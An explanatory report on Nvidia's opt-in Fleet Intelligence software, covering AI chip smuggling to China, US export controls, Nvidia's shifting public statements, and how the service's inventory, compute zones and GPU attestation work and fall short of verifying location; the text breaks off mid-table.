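# Nvidia's opt-in software for verifying where its data-center GPUs are

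## Chip smuggling and the idea of checking a GPU's location

Fleet Intelligence is a service from Nvidia, the American company whose processors run most of the world's AI. Data-center operators install its software on their servers to monitor their hardware. The service can also estimate which country a processor is in from the delay in the machine's communication with Nvidia's servers, which has drawn the attention of governments. The United States restricts the sale of Nvidia's best processors to China. Smugglers have taken large numbers there anyway, and Nvidia has had few ways to find out where a processor went after it was sold.

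The processors are graphics processing units, or GPUs. The name comes from video games, where a computer has to repeat the same simple arithmetic for millions of pixels at once. Training and running AI models takes much the same kind of work on a far larger scale, so "AI chip" and "GPU" have become near synonyms. A data-center GPU has little in common with the card in a gaming PC. Server makers mount several in one machine, operators fill halls with these machines, and the prices are high. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites a smuggler who handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or $50,000 a chip. The H100 and H200 belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation. The faster B200 and B300 belong to the next generation, Blackwell, which is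 followed by Vera Rubin.

### The export controls

The US Commerce Department put export controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022 and tightened them a year later, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggled computing power by the research institute Epoch AI. Nvidia designed a weaker Hopper chip, the H20, to stay within the limits. Commerce began requiring a license for the H20 too in April 2025, then lifted the restriction in July. In January 2026, Commerce loosened the rules again by reviewing license applications for some chips case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, Fox Business reported in *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China*. Approved Chinese customers could now buy the H200, though Newsday noted that they could not buy Blackwell or Rubin chips.

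Washington says its chip export controls are meant to keep adversaries from developing and deploying advanced AI. A group of Democratic senators feared that sales to China would help its military, make cyberattacks on the United States more effective, and strengthen the Chinese economy, according to Newsday. The controls have force because China depends on foreign hardware. CNAS looked at 22 notable AI models that were developed only in China and whose training hardware was public, and found that just two were trained on Chinese chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called the restrictions a "failure" and argued that they speed up China's own chip industry, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House considering chip tracking to curb AI hardware smuggling to China*.

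The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers and enforces the controls, but its budget is small for the amount of work involved. CNAS put that budget at $191 million in 2025, with about $55 million going to export enforcement, and estimated that smugglers had probably made $140 million in profit from just three cases reported in the press. Penalties have since grown. Fortune (2026) counted nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures that BIS announced in the twelve months to May 2026 over semiconductor technology smuggled to China. More than half of that came from one case about chipmaking equipment, so the total is a poor measure of how well BIS polices GPUs.

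### How chips reach China, and how many

US export controls still apply to a chip after its first sale. A company in Malaysia may lawfully import H100s, but it needs a US license to send them on to China. Diversion usually begins with a lawful import like this. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described how a shell company or distributor in the importing country then relabels the GPUs, ships them to China and disappears. Chinese sellers have told reporters that they disguise shipments as tea or toys, CNAS notes.

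CNAS distinguishes this small-volume trade from a larger one, in which smugglers set up a real cloud provider in a third country. The provider buys in bulk from server makers or Nvidia, keeps some of the chips and re-exports the rest. This larger trade must be much harder to catch at the point of sale, since the buyer has data centers and a plausible reason to want thousands of GPUs.

C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, or an average of some $270,000 each. In the biggest criminal case, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a company that served as a conduit to China. Epoch AI points out that the indictment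 explicitly places only $510 million worth of those servers in China, though it also alleges that most of what the company ordered went there.

Nobody knows how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. For 2024 alone, CNAS gave a median estimate of 140,000 chips and a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In April 2026, Epoch AI published a median estimate of 660,000 "H100-equivalents" smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity, so one B200 counts as more than one. Epoch AI's median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

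Epoch AI's published figure blends two estimates. The first is based on indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which point to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing hardware. The researchers adjusted that total down for false or overstated allegations and up for undetected cases, which gave a median of about 530,000. The second estimate, based on the number of dealers in China's gray market and the volume each one sells, had a median of about 700,000.

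That agreement is somewhat reassuring, but some of the evidence behind it is thin. Two cases, Supermicro and a Singapore cloud provider named Megaspeed, supply almost nine tenths of the hardware in Epoch AI's list of diversion cases. Neither had been proven when Epoch AI wrote, and its model allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China. To adjust for undetected diversion, the researchers guessed that about a quarter of it comes to light, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The CNAS estimate is not independent support, because Epoch AI drew on it for the gray-market half of the model. An order of magnitude of hundreds of thousands of chips seems reasonably reliable, but the specific figure of 660,000 is not reliable by itself. Epoch AI also counted only hardware that physically entered China, leaving out the computing power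 that Chinese companies rent from data centers abroad.

For most of this period, Nvidia denied that much chip smuggling was happening. In May 2025, Huang said at Computex, a trade fair in Taiwan, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen Huang says ‘There’s no evidence of any AI chip diversion’*). The same year, after the AI developer Anthropic called for stricter enforcement, Fortune quoted an Nvidia spokesperson dismissing "tall tales" of heavy, sensitive electronics traveling in fake baby bumps or alongside live lobsters. The spokesperson's reply didn't address the main allegation, that chips were being smuggled as ordinary freight with false paperwork. In December 2025, Nvidia called a report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips "far-fetched", but promised to look into any credible tip (Alleyne, 2025, *Nvidia Calls DeepSeek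 Smuggling Claims ‘Far-Fetched’*).

By October 2026 Nvidia had shifted from saying there was no smuggling to saying there was very little. After an Israeli security firm found 32 B300s on the network of the state-owned China Telecom, Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", Tom's Hardware reported in *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. On 1 December Huang acknowledged under oath, in a closed session with members of the House, that some chips had gone to China, according to Representative Gregory Meeks, whom Deutscher quotes in *Jensen Huang acknowledges some Nvidia chips were diverted to China* (2026). Two days later Huang told the Senate Banking Committee in public, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."

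Huang conceded that smuggling happens but didn't say how much. Calling it "a drop in the bucket" may be defensible, depending on what it is compared with. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips is roughly 3% of the world's AI computing power, which is small relative to Nvidia's total sales. For the export controls, the relevant comparison is with China's AI computing power, and the same chips make up about a third of that.

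### What a seller can see after delivery

Nvidia's chips mostly reach their users through other companies. Huang called the supply chain "very complicated" and told the senators that Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, who combine them with other companies' components and sell the machines to data centers or cloud providers, as The Straits Times reported in *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Any of those buyers may resell the machines. A GPU works without contacting Nvidia, so a server that has been resold twice can run for years without Nvidia learning of the sales. In June 2025, CNAS was still recommending that BIS require that it be notified when someone exports, re-exports or transfers ownership of a controlled chip.

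One existing safeguard is vetting customers before a sale. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the committee, Huang described a global team that evaluates potential sales, does due diligence on customers and looks for red flags. Patrick reports in *Nvidia denies Latin America role in chip smuggling* that, according to Nvidia's chief for Latin America, the company screens out suspicious bulk orders from unfamiliar countries. This vetting should stop a careless shell company, but a functioning cloud provider that intends to pass on only part of its order shows fewer warning signs.

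Nvidia's other safeguard is to send staff to customers' sites after shipment to check that products are still where the rules permit them to be. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia's inventory across the company's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. An inventory can reveal a gap of 50,000 chips, but it cannot show where they went. Huang told the senators that Nvidia became suspicious when Megaspeed would not let its staff inspect some servers that were still in their boxes, and that Nvidia's general counsel then put the company on a no-ship list. Deutscher reports that Nvidia still sold Megaspeed more than $800 million worth of chips after adding it to a block list. Megaspeed and Nvidia both deny wrongdoing.

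A visit also requires the customer's cooperation and staff to travel to the site, and it shows only where the servers were that day. Huang concedes in his written statement that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

Location verification would let somebody check repeatedly, from a distance, whether a chip is in the country or at the site where it should be. GPS is unsuitable because its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data center, as Transformer explains, and are easy to fake, which matters when the person holding the chip has a reason to lie. Most proposals therefore use the network connection. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a message quickly enough must be within a certain distance of the server that sent it. This gives only a rough location, but that may be enough to tell Malaysia from China. CNAS recommended in 2025 that chip designers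 add software that lets owners prove a chip is not in China, and suggested that BIS make periodic proof a condition of importing chips.

By late 2025 Nvidia was under pressure from Congress. In May, Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require mechanisms for verifying the location of exported chips. The White House's July AI Action Plan, in the passage that Transformer quotes, recommended only that the government look into using "new and existing location verification features" to keep advanced AI chips out of countries of concern.

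### Timeline

- May 2025: Cotton introduces the Chip Security Act. Huang says there is no evidence of diversion.
- July 2025: The White House publishes the AI Action Plan, with its sentence on location verification.
- December 2025: Nvidia confirms that it is building optional monitoring software that can estimate which country a GPU is in.
- May 2026: Nvidia makes the service generally available under the name Fleet Intelligence.
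- 30 November 2026: Nvidia announces that it will require Fleet Intelligence of "neoclouds", companies that mainly rent out GPU computing power, outside the United States.
- 1 and 3 December 2026: Huang acknowledges to the House, and then publicly to the Senate, that smugglers have taken Nvidia chips to China.

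## What Nvidia announced, and what it confirmed about location

Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) first reported the monitoring service on 9 December 2025. The next day Nvidia published a blog post about the service, and Reuters updated its story to add that the company had confirmed the technology. The story is therefore sometimes dated 10 December.

### The Reuters report

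Unnamed people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Nvidia had built technology that could indicate which country its chips were operating in. They described an optional software update that would use the GPUs' confidential-computing features, which protect data in use and let outsiders verify the processor. Reuters also reported, apparently from the same people, that Nvidia had demonstrated the feature privately in recent months, but did not say who had seen the demonstrations.

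An Nvidia official, also unnamed, said the company built the software so that customers could track the overall computing performance of their chips, as companies with large numbers of data-center processors commonly do. The software would also use the delay in communication with Nvidia's servers to estimate a chip's location, about as accurately as other internet-based services can. Blackwell chips would get the feature first because they have more security features for attestation (a signed statement from a chip that lets a remote party check its identity and firmware) than Hopper or the still older Ampere generation. Nvidia was looking at options for the older chips.

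Nvidia's two-sentence on-the-record statement was much vaguer. It described an agent, a program customers install on their servers, that would let operators "monitor the health and inventory of their entire AI GPU fleet". It did not mention countries, delay or smuggling. Nvidia sent the same statement to Tom's Hardware, which published *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*.

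On Wednesday Reuters changed the opening of its story, replacing the reference to unnamed sources with "the company confirmed". Deccan Chronicle ran the new version as *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*. The added quotations from Nvidia were denials. Nvidia said that it could not remotely control customers' systems, that the telemetry (the readings a machine reports about itself) was "read only", and that "There is no kill switch." Reuters quoted nobody at Nvidia confirming that the software could indicate a country. Tom's Hardware wrote that Nvidia did not deny the capability but had "not formally confirmed" it.

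The confirmation is still fairly solid, because an official who explains how the software will estimate location, and how accurately, has in effect confirmed that it can. But it is public only in Reuters' paraphrase, and Nvidia did not repeat it when describing the service in its own words.

### Nvidia's blog post

Nvidia's post of 10 December, *Opt-In NVIDIA Software Enables Data Center Fleet Management*, was written for data center operators. It described a service that would help them stay within their energy budgets, find hot spots and airflow problems before chips overheated, keep software settings consistent, and spot failing parts early. Customers who opted in would install a software agent that would send readings from each server, or "node", to a portal on Nvidia's cloud platform. They could then view the whole fleet on a dashboard and generate reports.

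Much of the post is reassurance. Nvidia promised to make the agent open source so outsiders could audit it. The software would be unable to change a GPU's configuration or operations, and customers would manage the data themselves. Nvidia also wrote that its GPUs do not have "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors".

In the post, Nvidia did not mention export controls, smuggling, or estimating location from delay. It used the word "locations" once, when explaining that customers can view their GPUs by "compute zones", meaning "groups of nodes enrolled in the same physical or cloud locations".

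Journalists drew opposite conclusions from this. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* cited the compute zones as evidence that the software could detect where the hardware was. TechRadar's *Nvidia develops new software to help track chips following smuggling discovery* stated that "Location tracking isn't included".

Compute zones are poor evidence that the software detects location, because customers define them. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, a customer creates zones for data centers, states or countries and then assigns machines to them by hand. Nvidia's *Inventory* explains that, since version 1.4.2, the customer instead passes the zone's name to the agent while enrolling a machine, and a machine without one shows up as "Unassigned". A company that moved its servers from Malaysia to China could presumably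 leave the zone unchanged.

TechRadar went too far in the other direction. CNBC, whose report Vietnam Star republished, noticed that a screenshot in the blog post showed a machine's location and its IP address, which identifies its internet connection. Lukasz Olejnik, a senior research fellow at King's College London, told CNBC that Nvidia had not specified whether the data came from "customer input, network data, cloud provider metadata, or other methods". He added that the network address sent with the telemetry might, in principle, be enough to locate a machine.

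Nvidia's *Get inventory report*, a reference page for programmers, describes the record that the service returns for each machine. Besides the compute zone, the record has a "geoLocation" entry with fields for city, region, country, latitude and longitude. In Nvidia's sample record, the machine is in Baltimore. The service therefore gives customers a location for their machines, but the page does not explain where the location comes from. It could come from measurements of delay, an ordinary lookup of the IP address (which is in the same record), or something the customer typed in.

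### From GPU Health to Fleet Intelligence

The monitoring service was called GPU Health before it became Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia was already using the phrase in December 2025, when it told CNBC that "For GPU health" it had no features for controlling customers' systems. On the GPU Health web page, Nvidia invited data-center customers to apply for early access. It did not list location verification among the service's functions, which it grouped under three headings: inventory and visualization; reporting, alerts and health checks; and integrity and attestation.

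By 3 March 2026, Nvidia had kept its December promise by publishing the agent's source code under the new name, with a license that lets anyone inspect and reuse it. In the summary released with the 28 April version, Nvidia listed what the agent monitors: the GPUs' power, temperature, memory use and errors; the server's processor, disk and network use; and its drivers and other software. Location is not on the list, but that does not rule out location tracking, because Nvidia's servers could work out a location from the connection without the agent collecting one.

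The service became generally available in May. In the announcement, Nvidia kept the three groups of functions from the GPU Health page and still called the dashboard the "Health portal" in places. Nvidia said that feedback from early-access customers, including Lambda and IREN, had shaped the service. It was now offering the service free to owners and operators of its data-center GPUs and to cloud tenants. It listed no function called location verification and did not mention delay.

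Nvidia had planned to start with Blackwell. At general availability, Fleet Intelligence supported Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but attestation worked only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. An H100, which is a Hopper GPU, could report its temperature to the service but could not use attestation to prove its identity.

The release notes for versions 1.1 to 1.9 of Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* list mostly alerts, charts and bug fixes, and none of the entries introduces location verification. Version 1.4 added support for data-center GPUs from the Ampere and Ada Lovelace lines, which the service had previously rejected. Version 1.5 added a feature that measures how long machine information takes to reach Nvidia's system, which Nvidia says is for performance monitoring and troubleshooting.

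In version 1.9, Nvidia shortened "geoLocation" to "location" and renamed "integrityCheck" to "verificationCheck". The renamed check still tests whether the GPU is authentic and its firmware unmodified. Nothing in the release notes indicates that it also tests the location, but the new names could mislead readers into thinking it does, because they appear close together in the records.

Version 1.5 also introduced signed inventory reports, which bring the service closer to export enforcement. Nvidia's *Reports*, a documentation page online by August 2026, recommends them for "regulatory compliance, audits, and supply-chain verification workflows". A regulator who receives such a report can check that Nvidia's service produced it and that nobody has altered it since. But the report would still pass this check if the service had recorded the wrong country for a server.

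Nvidia finally made location central to its description of Fleet Intelligence on 30 November 2026. In the press release about its compliance programs, under a heading about combating smuggling and diversion, Nvidia called the software a secure tool that customers can use to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". The same release contained the requirement for neoclouds outside the United States. Nvidia said it introduced the tool in 2025, which fits the dates of the blog post and early access but not general availability.

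Nvidia used the strong word "verify" in the release but did not explain how the tool verifies a location or how accurately. The company may have added a capability without listing it in the release notes. More likely, the service could already report a location, judging by the location entry in the older records, and Nvidia had only just begun to advertise it.

The table traces the main claims to the people who made them. "Launch post" means the announcement of general availability.

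| Claim | Who made it | When | Does an Nvidia document state it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The technology can indicate which country a chip is in | Unnamed sources, then Nvidia according to Reuters | 9 and 10 December 2025 | Not in the blog post or launch post; the technical documentation has a country entry for each machine |
| The software estimates location from delay | An unnamed Nvidia official | 9 December 2025 | Not in the blog post, launch post, release notes or press release |
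| The estimate is about as accurate as those of other internet services | An unnamed Nvidia official | 9 December 2025 | Not in any of those four documents |
| The location feature uses confidential computing | Unnamed sources | 9 December 2025 | Only for integrity checks, in the launch post |
| The service is optional and read-only, with an open-source agent | Nvidia | 10 December 2025 | Yes, in the blog post |
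| Nvidia's GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors | Nvidia | 10 December 2025 | Yes, in the blog post |
| Customers can verify the identity and location of their products | Nvidia | 30 November 2026 | Yes, in the press release |

### Tracking without tracking hardware

Nvidia's denial of "hardware tracking technology" is compatible with what its official told Reuters if the phrase means a component in the chip that determines and reports its location. The monitoring service does not need such a component. The customer installs a program on the server, the program contacts Nvidia over the internet, and the connection gives clues to the server's location. A website can guess a visitor's country in a similar way, even if the visitor's laptop has no GPS. If the customer removes the program, the GPU keeps working but the readings stop.

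Nvidia had made this distinction four months earlier, in an August 2025 blog post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It argued against proposals for built-in controls that could disable a GPU without the user's consent, comparing them to a car dealership keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a car it had sold. It considered monitoring software acceptable if customers knew about it and agreed to it: "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors."

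The other denials don't bear on location. A kill switch would let somebody turn a chip off. Read-only telemetry means that Nvidia's servers can't write anything back to the chip, but estimating a location requires only reading data.

Still, the denial covers less than it might seem to. If Reuters' sources were right that the feature uses confidential computing, it depends on a hardware key inside the GPU. The key doesn't reveal where the GPU is, but it helps tie a location reading to that particular GPU, which makes it harder for a smuggler to have a different machine answer in its place. A Chinese regulator could reasonably call that combination tracking, even if everything Nvidia wrote was accurate. The feature was also opt-in for every customer in December 2025, but Nvidia's later requirement removes that choice for neoclouds outside the United States.

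### Why Nvidia described it differently to different audiences

Washington and Beijing disagreed over whether Nvidia's chips should be trackable. In Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (5 August 2025), a senior American official said the government was discussing changes to software or to the chips themselves. The week before, Beijing had summoned Nvidia's representatives over American efforts to track chips and other alleged security risks in the H20. By December, CNBC reported, Chinese officials had stopped local technology companies from buying from Nvidia.

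The monitoring service became public the same week President Trump said he would allow exports of the H200 to China. Beijing was reportedly undecided about letting the chips in. Nvidia stood to gain a large market if Beijing agreed, and a company post about software that could determine which country a chip was in would have given Chinese officials a reason to refuse. Customers elsewhere might have objected too. In its August post, Nvidia had warned that backdoors and kill switches would "fracture trust in U.S. technology", and it had an obvious interest in avoiding that suspicion about its monitoring service.

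The software's ability to estimate location was a selling point in Washington. Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, and Nvidia opposed proposals to put tracking devices in its hardware. Working software made it easier for officials to argue that a mandate was unnecessary. Some customers might also welcome the feature. Olejnik told CNBC that companies affected by export controls could use the system to prove to regulators that their GPUs were still in approved locations.

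A year later, Nvidia's most pressing audience was Congress. The company issued the press release the day before House lawmakers questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours, and three days before his Senate hearing. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reported that he told the Senate hearing Nvidia was working to strengthen its safeguards. It was useful for Nvidia to have already announced a tool for verifying locations in government audits.

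Nvidia has not explained its choice of words in any of these documents, so the case for these motives rests on timing. Another possible explanation is that Fleet Intelligence really is mainly a maintenance tool, as the official told Reuters. The many alerts and charts in the release notes support this. Engineers deciding whether to install the agent would probably care more about overheating than about export law, which may fully explain why the launch post leaves out the location feature. This explanation is less convincing for the December 2025 blog post. Nvidia published that post the day after Reuters reported that the software could indicate a chip's country, and the post denied hardware tracking but did not address the report.

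## The installed software and how a GPU proves its identity

The agent sends hardware readings to Nvidia's cloud service, and Nvidia mostly has to trust that they are accurate. The agent also forwards a signed proof of identity from each newer GPU, which Nvidia can check. Nvidia has published manuals for both the agent and the cloud service, but source code only for the agent.

### Installing the agent

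The customer installs the agent on each Linux server it wants to monitor. The agent comes as an ordinary software package or as a chart for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Installing the package requires full administrator rights on the server, according to Nvidia's installation notes.

Nvidia built the agent from existing tools. GPUd, an open-source program, monitors servers for GPU faults. Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) reads a GPU's sensors and error counters. The Attestation SDK is a toolkit that requests a GPU's signed proof of identity.

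Nvidia's *Usage*, a manual page for the agent, describes how the customer then enrolls the server. The agent first checks that the server has a supported GPU, recent enough versions of the driver and DCGM, and the attestation tool, though the customer can override a failed check. The customer next creates a token in Nvidia's web portal and gives it to the agent, which exchanges it with Nvidia's service for a longer-term credential. The agent also stores three of the service's addresses, for metrics, logs and a "nonce", a random number used in attestation. None of these steps checks which country the server is in. The server should appear in the portal within about five minutes.

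A customer can opt out with a single command, which deletes the credential and the addresses so that the agent stops sending data. The agent also has an offline mode, in which it writes its readings to files on the server and sends nothing.

A server stays in the customer's inventory report after it leaves the service. Nvidia records the removal date and keeps the original enrollment date even if the customer enrolls the server again. An auditor could therefore see, for example, that a data center had 64 servers enrolled in the spring and 56 in the autumn, but the report would not show whether the other eight had broken down or been shipped to China.

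### What the agent reads

According to Nvidia's *Architecture*, the agent gets most of its GPU readings through the driver and DCGM. It uses them to assess whether each part is healthy, then sends the results to Nvidia. The customer can also feed the readings into its own monitoring tools.

Nvidia's *Configuration* lists everything the agent can monitor. Besides power, temperature, errors and the basic state of the server, the list includes the GPUs' clock speed and utilization, and the links that connect GPUs to each other and to the rest of the server. Customers can switch off any of these components individually, and they can change how often the agent does its work:

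| Task | Default interval | Limits on the customer's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Check the health of each component | 1 minute | 1 second to 24 hours |
| Send health data to Nvidia | 1 minute | 1 second to 24 hours |
| Send an inventory of the server | 1 hour | At least 5 minutes, or off |
| Request attestation from the GPUs | 24 hours | At least 5 minutes, or off |

The inventory is probably more useful for export enforcement than the temperatures. Nvidia's *Get detailed node information* lists fields for each GPU's serial number, the server's public and private IP addresses, the hardware addresses of its network cards, and its software versions. A regulator could compare the serial numbers with sales records to find out who originally bought the chips.

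According to Nvidia, the agent collects only machine telemetry and state data. None of the components on the list reads the AI models or data that a GPU is processing. According to Nvidia's *Releases*, version 1.3.0 of the agent disabled a potentially sensitive component, "accelerator-nvidia-processes", by default. Its name suggests that it looked at which programs were using a GPU. Even without it, minute-by-minute figures for power and utilization would show when a customer was running a large job, which is one reason customers might hesitate to share them.

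Nvidia keeps the data for 365 days unless the customer chooses another period, according to the Nvidia user guide for version 1.1. It also collects anonymous fault data from all its customers, which it plans to use to predict hardware failures.

The customer configures the agent through a file on the server or through Kubernetes. Customers who doubt that the agent is read-only can write its output to a local file and inspect it, or read the source code.

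Read-only operation protects the customer from Nvidia, but it does little to stop a dishonest customer from sending false data. The customer controls the machine the agent runs on, and the open-source license lets anyone modify the code. A smuggler with a competent programmer could presumably alter the agent to report healthy GPUs at normal temperatures in a server that no longer exists. Attestation is meant to make at least the GPU's identity hard to fake.

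### Who decides where a compute zone is

According to Nvidia's *Grouping and Tagging*, each compute zone in the portal has a location and contains node groups, which represent clusters of similar machines.

The customer declares that location. An administrator can edit a zone's GPS coordinates in the portal or send the service a request using the format in Nvidia's *Update compute zone*, which has optional fields for city, region, country, latitude and longitude. Nvidia describes no check on what the administrator enters. A company could apparently change a zone's listed location from Kuala Lumpur to Singapore by entering new coordinates, without moving any servers.

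The customer also chooses each server's zone, and the agent reports to the service whatever zone name the customer gave it.

Nvidia does not document how the service fills in the location entry in each server's own record, but the service most likely copies it from the zone. In Nvidia's *Get node groups*, the zone's location has the same five fields under the name "computeZoneGeoLocation", and the sample values match those in the server's record, including the coordinates. The match is only weak evidence, because the sample values are clearly placeholders. Nvidia's sample server has the status "Verified" even though the same record reports that its attestation failed.

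The service could instead look up the server's public IP address. This would depend less on the customer's honesty, but a customer can route the agent's traffic through a proxy, an intermediate computer whose address Nvidia would see in place of the server's. Operators often use proxies for security, so a proxy would not by itself be suspicious.

Declared locations are good enough for maintenance, because an engineer who needs to find an overheating server has no reason to lie about which building it is in. Declared locations are much less useful against smuggling, where a regulator wants to check the customer's own statement about location.

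### Attestation, step by step

Attestation relies on a private key inside each GPU. The GPU can sign messages with this key, and a certificate that traces back to Nvidia's root certificate shows that the key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip. Copying the serial number off a GPU's label is therefore not enough to impersonate it.

Nvidia outlines the process in its launch post, and the fields in the inventory report fill in several details:

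1. The agent obtains a nonce, a random number that serves as a challenge, apparently from Nvidia's service.
2. Using the Attestation SDK, the agent asks the GPU for measurements of its firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip. A measurement is a short digital fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters the firmware.
3. The GPU signs a report containing the measurements and the nonce. Nvidia calls this the evidence.
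4. The evidence travels over a secure channel to the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service (NRAS).
5. NRAS checks the signature, the certificate and the nonce. It then compares the measurements with a Reference Integrity Manifest, a file of expected values that Nvidia produces when it builds each version of the firmware.
6. NRAS returns a pass or fail to Fleet Intelligence, and the portal displays the result.

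Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* calls the expected values "golden" measurements. Nvidia signs them, so an attacker who has altered a GPU's firmware cannot simply supply a list of values that matches it.

According to Nvidia's *Command Reference*, the attestation tool checks evidence on the customer's own machine by default. A dishonest customer could alter a local checker to pass everything. Fleet Intelligence instead uses the remote service, which sends its result directly to another Nvidia system.

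The check includes the status of the GPU's certificate, and the report has a field for the reason Nvidia revoked the certificate, if it did. Nvidia could presumably revoke the certificate of a chip it knew was stolen, and the chip would then fail attestation but still run AI models.

Fleet Intelligence runs the check daily or on demand. That should be often enough to notice smuggling, since moving a rack of servers between countries takes more than a day. The servers would either miss checks or resume them from their new site. If they resumed from China, they would still pass a check that relied on attestation alone.

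### Why the challenge has to be new

The nonce prevents an operator from reusing old reports. Suppose an operator in Malaysia records a valid signed report from every GPU and then ships the GPUs to China. If NRAS accepted old reports, a single computer left in Malaysia could send the recordings every day, and the whole fleet would seem to still be there. But each challenge contains a new random number that the GPU must sign and nobody knows in advance, so the recordings are useless.

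Nvidia's launch post doesn't mention a nonce, but the technical documentation shows that Fleet Intelligence uses one. The agent stores an address for the nonce at enrollment. The inventory report has a field for whether the nonce in the GPU's signed report matches the expected one, and its sample error messages include "NONCE_NOT_MATCHING". The attestation tool can read evidence from a file instead of a live GPU, which makes it more important to check for old evidence.

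The manuals do not say how quickly a GPU must answer. Intel, whose Trust Authority service passes evidence from Nvidia GPUs to NRAS, warns that a nonce may expire if the service is slow. A limit of minutes or even hours would be enough to stop the Malaysian operator, whose chips are already in a shipping container. But it would not help determine how far away a GPU is, because a message can travel around the world in a fraction of a second.

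### Support by chip generation

As at launch, only the newest two generations can use attestation:

| Generation | Monitoring | Attestation in Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Ampere and Ada Lovelace | Yes, since agent version 1.3.0 | No |
| Hopper | Yes | No |
| Blackwell | Yes | Yes |
| Vera Rubin | Yes | Yes |

Hopper's place in the table is surprising, because Hopper GPUs support attestation. The sample evidence in Nvidia's *Introduction* to its attestation tool comes from a Hopper GPU and includes a nonce, a firmware version and a certificate.

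Nvidia writes in its installation notes that attestation for Fleet Intelligence works only on Blackwell and newer GPUs, and that it "applies to non-CC mode systems". CC stands for confidential computing, a mode that protects the customer's data even from the operator. Operators can also run GPUs in the ordinary mode, without that protection. Hopper probably supports attestation only in CC mode, while Blackwell also supports it in the ordinary mode, which would explain the restriction. Nvidia does not give this as the reason, but it would fit what an unnamed Nvidia official told Reuters in December 2025, that Blackwell has more security features for attestation.

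The same remark is compatible with what Reuters' sources said, that the location feature would use the GPUs' confidential-computing features, if "features" means the components of confidential computing and not the mode. Nvidia's launch post describes the integrity check as "Leveraging technology from NVIDIA Confidential Computing solutions". That technology includes the key in the chip, the signed measurements and NRAS, which Fleet Intelligence can use while the GPU runs in its ordinary mode.

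Using the ordinary mode makes the service practical for more customers, but a pass gives no assurance about the operating system or the agent, both of which the customer can alter. For Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia describes only a check of the GPU, whereas Intel describes its own service checking the GPU together with a protected environment on the server's main processor.

The lack of support for Hopper matters for export controls because the H200, which the US government now lets approved Chinese customers buy, is a Hopper chip. Fleet Intelligence can record the serial number that an H200's server reports, but it cannot use the GPU's signature to check that number.

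Nvidia has since added another way to collect data from servers. *Get nodes overview and states*, which uses the field names introduced in version 1.9, describes an "out-of-band" source: the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets operators manage a server even when its main operating system is off. Its records have their own verification result, so an operator may eventually be able to verify GPUs without the agent. Nvidia already offers attestation through this controller for its data processing units, which handle network traffic, and *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* includes a safeguard to keep each request "fresh and secure". However, the public IP address is blank in Fleet Intelligence's out-of-band records, so they lack one of the simplest clues to a server's country.

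### What a pass proves

A pass is strong evidence that a genuine Nvidia GPU with known, unmodified firmware signed a recent challenge. An attacker would have to extract a key from a chip, find a flaw in the firmware or compromise Nvidia's systems to fake a pass, so it is far better evidence than a recorded serial number.

Passing the check does not show where the GPU is. The firmware measurements are the same in Texas and Shenzhen, and Nvidia does not describe the GPU as signing an IP address or coordinates. The GPU's signature also does not protect the temperature, zone name or location in the same record. An auditor who sees "Verified" next to "Malaysia" could easily assume that the location has been verified.

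Attestation may not show that the GPU is in the server that reported it. A server in Malaysia could forward the challenge over the internet to a GPU in China and send back the signed answer as its own. The smuggler would have to write special software but would not have to modify the GPU. Nvidia describes no defense against this in its account of attestation. Measuring how quickly the answer comes back could help, since the detour takes time.

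Attestation also does not identify the user. A cloud company in Singapore can rent its GPUs to a Chinese developer over the internet, and the chips will pass the check every day because they have not moved.

A passing result covers only the GPUs the customer enrolled. If a company buys 10,000 GPUs, enrolls 8,000 and sells the rest, its dashboard can still show every enrolled GPU passing. Someone would notice the missing 2,000 only by comparing the inventory with the sales records.

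### Location and delay in the public code and manuals

If the agent measured delay in order to estimate location, one might expect to find a component, a setting or a result for it. The public material contains location fields but no such measurement:

| Material | Version | Location | Delay measurement for location |
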